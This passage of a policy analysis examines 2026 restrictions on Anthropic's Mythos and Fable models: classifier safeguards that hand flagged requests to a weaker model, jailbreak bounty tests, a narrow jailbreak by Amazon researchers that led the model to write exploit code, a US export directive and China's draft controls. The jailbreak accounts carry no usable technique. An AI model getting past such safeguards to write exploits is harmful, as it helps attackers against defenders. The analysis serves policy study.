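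Anthropic has since widened access in several ways. One, introduced in August and described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), gives customers the model's results without letting them use the model directly. They submit their code, and the system returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Since they can't give the model other instructions, they can't ask it to write an exploit. This reaches many more defenders than a list of partners can. An attacker could still find flaws in someone else's open-source code by submitting a copy, unless Anthropic checks who is responsible for the code.

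In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the most specialised of its three tiers of vetted access, so the project's restriction became a standing system with no end date. The company also began offering free security scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. When it announced this help, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

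### Claude Fable 5

Nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but it has extra classifiers that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to use its answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

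This design restricts only what the more capable model can do beyond Opus 4.8. Anyone whose request triggers a classifier, whether an attacker or an honest user, still gets the help Opus 4.8 would have given. If Opus 4.8 can already do the task, sending the request to it prevents no harm, but the user also loses very little. The design therefore fits the idea of marginal risk better than an outright refusal does.

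Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers catch many requests that it thought were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Someone who gets a little way past the classifiers will therefore reach only harmless or mildly risky answers. A wider margin inconveniences more honest users, and Anthropic made Fable 5's wider than any earlier model's.

#### The evidence behind the design

The evidence was strongest for hacking. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the classifiers for a reward, and none found a universal jailbreak. In another test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests, even when the tester added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, that test used single requests, and a real attacker would keep trying. The AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing.

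Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaking the classifiers slow and difficult enough that it would notice a jailbreak before anyone used it on a large scale. It did not claim that the classifiers were unbeatable. To help detect jailbreaks, it began keeping all traffic to its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days. The records could reveal an attack split into many innocent-looking requests over a week or two. They are less useful against a year-long biological project, because Anthropic will have deleted most of the early requests before the later ones arrive.

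The case for the very broad block on biology was weaker. Anthropic was worried about well-resourced attackers and cited a test on a type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialised programs did. Such predictions are a step in designing viruses, but Anthropic described shell assembly as the simplest trait to predict. The result suggested that the model might help an expert with part of a dangerous project, but it hardly justified blocking most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic blocked them mainly because it wanted to release the model quickly.

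#### Who decided and what would end it

Anthropic made the decision after the American and British governments and several private organisations had tested the safeguards. It set different conditions for easing different parts of the restriction. Anthropic said it would keep blocking work such as writing exploits and testing a company's defences by attacking them until it had better ways to limit access to trusted people. Outsiders could check whether a system for doing this existed, and the company opened an expanded one in October. For biology, it promised only to narrow the block as soon as possible, so researchers could not have known in June whether to wait or make other plans. It narrowed the block in August.

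The basic arrangement has lasted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 available to everyone and Mythos 5.1 available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic released another version of each in November.

### The export-control directive of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect on arrival at 5:21 p.m. In the worldwide shutdown that followed, the defenders in Project Glasswing who had switched to Mythos 5 also lost access to it.

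The letter gave no details of the security concern. The reported trigger was a finding by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards by wording a request in a particular way. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the flaws were minor, already known, and within reach of other public models. The company warned that if a narrow jailbreak like this one justified recalling a model, no developer could release a new one. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a law with clear and fair procedures.

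Anthropic later published test results showing that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so the government or a competitor could repeat the test. If the result is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Somebody might still have been able to develop it into a more dangerous one, and officials who had just learned of it could reasonably have wanted to find out whether this was possible. They could have asked Anthropic to test that within days, or to block the technique, before cutting off every foreign user.

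#### The legal basis

The directive rested on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department place temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

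Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that the department did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

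#### Testing and withdrawal

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if the government trusted those users more than it trusted the safeguards on the public version.

On 30 June the department withdrew the directive altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the shutdown was a poor response to the finding.

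It is still unclear which of these developments ended the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another company could not test its model against that standard. Riegler and colleagues describe the withdrawal as conditional on detecting security risks, working together on standards and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and to assign staff to help test them.

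These commitments may be more useful than the directive, because they let officials find a weakness before hundreds of millions of people depend on a model. But they are voluntary, and the directive's withdrawal left no public rule for when the department would issue another.

### OpenAI's vetted access and China's draft controls

OpenAI was already using a two-tier system for security work when Fable 5 came out. Axios reported in June that the company vetted security researchers as well as organisations before giving them access to models that could speed up their defensive work. Glasswing had admitted only organisations, and Anthropic was still planning a formal application process for Mythos 5.

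Letting people apply is fairer to small defenders than choosing partners by invitation, and it reaches people the developer would never have thought to invite. But the developer has to check thousands of strangers, and a criminal who passes the check gets the same abilities as everyone else. An invitation-only programme is easier to secure in the first weeks, but it becomes harder to justify as attackers' other tools improve while most defenders are still waiting for access.

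China's proposed export controls have a different purpose. On 16 October 2026 the government published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to setting up restricted models abroad, but not to foreigners' use of them through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

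The Chinese commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims, but the draft would do little to stop foreign criminals, who could still use Chinese models online. The American directive, by contrast, treated online use as an export. Leaving online access alone has some merit, since a company that runs its own model can watch for abuse. The draft's rules on open-source exports could affect misuse more. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so even a few weeks' wait for a licence before each release would give defenders everywhere more time. But if licences are quick and routine, the rules will barely affect attackers.

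### Deciding when to end a restriction

The clearest reason to lift a restriction is that attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A developer can check this by testing the restricted model and the best open-weight model on the same attack with the same harness. This criterion is somewhat perverse because it lets the least careful developer decide when everyone else's restrictions end, but keeping a restriction that no longer prevents harm would only burden honest users.

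A restriction meant to give defenders a head start can also end once they have used the time to fix enough flaws. A good measure of this would be the share of the most serious flaws for which most users have installed a fix. Counting the flaws found would be misleading because, as Glasswing's backlog shows, flaws can be found faster than they are fixed. Defenders will never reach 100%, so whoever imposes the restriction should decide in advance what share is enough.

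Sometimes a developer should change the form of a restriction instead of ending it. Once the developer can identify trusted users or build a more precise filter, it can replace a broad block with a narrower one, as Anthropic did for biology in August. New evidence may also show that the model never made the attack much easier. A large trial in which novices did no better with the model than without it would be a strong reason to relax a block aimed at novices.

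These conditions only help if someone checks them, so every restriction needs a review date. Estimates of the open-weight lag for hacking range from about four to seven months, so reviewing hacking restrictions every three months would be reasonable. Nobody has a comparable estimate for biology, and large laboratory trials take longer, so reviewing those restrictions twice a year may be more realistic.

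A government order should lapse on the review date unless officials publish new evidence for keeping it. Officials would then have to justify the order, instead of the company and its customers having to argue against it. But it makes sense to keep a restriction on publishing the weights of a very capable model until there is evidence for lifting it, because nobody can reverse publication.

A developer earns money by releasing a model, so it may be too quick to decide that its safeguards are ready. It could also keep a restriction too long if exclusive access helps it win large customers. An outside tester such as CAISI or the AI Security Institute could judge whether the developer has met its own conditions for lifting the restriction, if the developer wrote them down beforehand.

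### Signs of a badly made restriction

Some faults in a restriction are visible as soon as a company or government announces it. For example, the company or government may name no attacker, or may name one and then restrict somebody else. The June directive relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the directive as written applied to a Canadian office worker and not to an American criminal.

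Calling a model dangerous also means little unless the announcement states what attackers can already do without it. The directive lacked this baseline too, which is why the argument about it turned so quickly to what GPT-5.5 could do. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 did offer a comparison, but with internet search engines, although by June 2026 an attacker's best alternative was another AI model.

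A restriction with no review date can stay in place after it has stopped being useful, even if nobody decided to keep it. A promise to relax it "as soon as possible" is no substitute for a date, because people who depend on the model can't plan around such a promise and nobody can tell when the developer has broken it.

A restriction meant to gain time should come with a task for that time and people able to do it. Project Glasswing had a clear task, to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them, but it equipped defenders to find flaws far faster than maintainers could fix them. Anthropic did not announce its $35 million fund for securing open-source software until August, more than four months after the project began. The fund consists of credits for using Claude and does not pay wages to the people who have to review the patches.
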